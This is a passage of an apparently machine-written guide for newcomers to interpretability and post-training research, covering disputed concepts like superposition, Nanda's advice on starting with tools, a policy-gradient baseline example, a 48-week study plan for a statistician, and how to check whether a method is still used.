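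After DeepMind changed direction, one commenter called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He had better grounds than most for saying so, since he had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine learning safety. But one successful forecast doesn't show how often his other forecasts were wrong. Elsewhere in the discussion, a researcher defending a theory about the history of AI admitted that it is easy, in hindsight, to find ways in which such a theory was right.

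Newcomers can write down their judgment of a method, the date and what would change their mind. In December 2026, for example, someone might write that averaging derivatives is worth understanding but any particular version of the Jacobian lens is replaceable. They could add that they will stop using the lens for detection if two independent comparisons find it does no better than counting words. A year later, they can check their judgment without relying on memory.

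### Disputed concepts and neglected methods

Superposition has guided research since 2020, though researchers have not agreed on how common it is. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team cited it as an example of a topic that had stayed relevant for years and across model designs. Ten months later, Cammarata argued that the field had misread the first evidence for it.

Superposition also outlasted other topics from the same period. In September 2023, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability* covered superposition, toy models and grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalize long after it has memorized its training data. By September 2025, Nanda no longer recommended research on toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, including his own work on grokking. He thought researchers had learned the main lesson, that such models can sometimes be understood, and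 doubted that more specific findings would carry over to real models.

A newcomer can safely study a disputed concept by choosing a question whose answer will be useful even if the concept turns out to be wrong. For example, measuring how well a neuron's apparent theme predicts its response to new texts would be informative whether or not Cammarata is right. But a new dictionary method for separating mixed neurons would be much less useful if most neurons turned out not to be mixed.

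Methods can also return after years of neglect. The logit lens, the study of single neurons and distillation all attracted new attention in 2026, each after a change elsewhere. Averaged derivatives corrected the logit lens's assumption about early layers, AI tools made it practical to examine hundreds of neurons, and reinforcement learning produced specialist models worth distilling.

These are the successes. Many neglected methods never return, so learning every old method in detail makes little sense. A sentence on why researchers stopped using each one takes little time to write and helps a newcomer notice when that reason no longer applies.

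### Starting with tools or with foundations

In September 2025, Nanda advised newcomers to interpretability to start experimenting early. He recommends spending at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on projects of one to five days each, before taking on longer projects in sprints of one or two weeks. He suggests moving on after each sprint unless the work is going very well. He says academics in particular often spend months reading papers before they write any code.

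For foundations, he wants newcomers to program a small transformer from scratch, and he considers linear algebra by far the most valuable mathematics. In an older guide, Nanda and Smith also begin with linear algebra, and say that people wildly overestimate the core skills they need. Beyond these foundations, he recommends learning to use a few techniques, including probes, existing sparse autoencoders and activation patching.

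Activation patching shows why practice helps. Nanda's example to Wiblin uses two prompts, a question about which sport Michael Jordan plays and the same question about Babe Ruth. Researchers run the model on the Ruth prompt, but in one part of the model they replace the activations with those from the Jordan prompt. If the answer changes from baseball to basketball, that part carried information about the athlete. The idea is quick to explain, but a newcomer who tries it soon has to decide which layer and token to patch, and what to conclude if several patches work.

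By contrast, the reinforcement learning chapter of Lambert's textbook derives the policy gradient before it introduces any named algorithm, then presents REINFORCE, RLOO, PPO and GRPO as variations on it. This approach suits post-training because the algorithms share so much mathematics. But Lambert warns that the data usually affects the result more than the algorithm does, and readers won't learn to notice bad data from a derivation.

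The case for starting with tools is strongest when the tools already work. Lindsey and colleagues argue that interpretability has reached this point, and that researchers should put more effort into using existing methods to learn about models. The main drawback is that a newcomer may mistake a currently popular tool for the subject itself. Nanda warns about this, describing fads that attract many researchers for about a year and saying that people who follow the field from a distance often work on topics that specialists have left.

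Nanda's advice reflects his own work and preferences. He trains people who mostly want to work on AI safety, often full-time, and he favours pragmatic projects over the more ambitious goal of completely reverse-engineering models. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that each side of that debate gets something important right and misses something. A newcomer should therefore read at least one defence of the ambitious approach, such as Gao's, before accepting Nanda's list of fads.

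For an established academic, the choice depends mostly on what they already know. A historian might need months of linear algebra before the experiments make sense. A statistician has most of the foundations but lacks experience with the models, so another mathematics course would be comfortable but would delay the harder work of getting that experience.

### A statistician with five hours a week

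A statistician who knows regression, likelihood and some Python, and can spend five hours a week on this for 48 weeks, has 240 hours a year. Nanda's month of basics is about 200 working hours, which would take this person 40 weeks. They need a shorter list and should start a project before finishing it.

| Weeks | Hours | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 30 | Program a small transformer while reading *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* |
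| 7–12 | 30 | Train probes, compute differences between average activations, and try activation patching on a small open model |
| 13–16 | 20 | Work through Lambert's derivation of the policy gradient, then the derivation of DPO |
| 17–18 | 10 | Read *Toy Models of Superposition*, then Cammarata's essay |
| 19–48 | 150 | Do one small project of about 30 hours, then a longer one |

The hours are rough estimates. Someone who has already chosen interpretability can postpone studying the policy gradient, and someone who has chosen post-training can spend less time on probes.

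Everything in the first 18 weeks is worth learning well enough to explain without notes. The policy gradient should go quickly because a statistician already knows its main parts. The expected reward is the sum of π(y)R(y) over responses y. Since ∇π = π∇ log π, its gradient is the average of:

R(y) × ∇ log π(y)

Statisticians call ∇ log π the score function, and its average is zero. Subtracting a constant baseline from R therefore leaves the average gradient unchanged but can greatly reduce the noise.

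The earlier example about the blue sky shows how much a baseline can reduce the variance of the gradient estimate. The policy gives responses A and B probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, and their rewards are 2.0 and 0.5. Suppose one parameter controls the log-odds of A, so that the score function is 0.6 for A and −0.4 for B. Without a baseline, the gradient estimate is 1.2 when A is sampled and −0.2 when B is sampled, with an average of 0.36 and a variance of 0.47. Subtracting the expected reward of 1.1 from each reward changes the two estimates to 0.54 and 0.24. Their average is still 0.36, but the variance falls to about 0.02. PPO's value model and GRPO's group average both estimate such a baseline.

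A good small project is to retrain a published probe for true and false statements on a newer model and test it on kinds of statement that the original study did not use. Nanda suggests a similar exercise. A statistician can add proper uncertainty estimates, a probe trained on random labels and a baseline that uses only the words in the text. How a detector's error rate changes on unfamiliar data will still matter when the model is out of date.

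The rest can wait until a project needs it, including training sparse autoencoders or transcoders, building attribution graphs, using natural language autoencoders and the newer lenses, and learning the differences between GRPO, DAPO and GSPO. Distillation from several teachers can also wait, as it requires specialist models that few university groups have. Google DeepMind's advice to try the simplest methods first suggests going further only once prompting, probing and steering have failed.

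Learning software can wait too. Neuronpedia (2026) announced a new engine for interpretability experiments in August, so a library that the statistician learned in January might no longer have been the best choice by autumn. They need only one library for the first project and can check for alternatives before the next.

### Checking whether a method is still used

Before building on a paper, the statistician should spend about an hour finding out what happened to its method. For example, after reading *AxBench*, they might want to know whether anyone should still use sparse autoencoders for steering.

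They can begin with the newest papers that cite it and note whether each one uses the method, compares against it or only mentions it, since citation counts mix all three. They should also look for replies and later versions, because a paper's title and main claim can change between first posting and publication. This search would turn up the 2026 reply, where they should pay particular attention to who tuned the baselines.

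Next, they can check whether anyone maintains the tools. Neuronpedia's announcements for May and June 2026 both include new sparse autoencoders, so the method still had support that summer. The July and October announcements feature the Jacobian lens and an improved version of it. Such announcements show which methods people can easily try, but a tool can stay online after most researchers have stopped using it. For post-training methods, recent model reports are more informative because they show what developers chose to run.

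Following the advice in Lamsiyah and colleagues' recent survey, the statistician would start with directions computed from the original activations and treat the dispute over steering as unresolved.

If the answer is still unclear, they can ask someone who worked on the method. Nanda advises writing to a paper's first author instead of its most famous one, because the first author is more likely to have time. A short, specific question works best, such as whether the author would still use the method for a new project and what they would compare it with.
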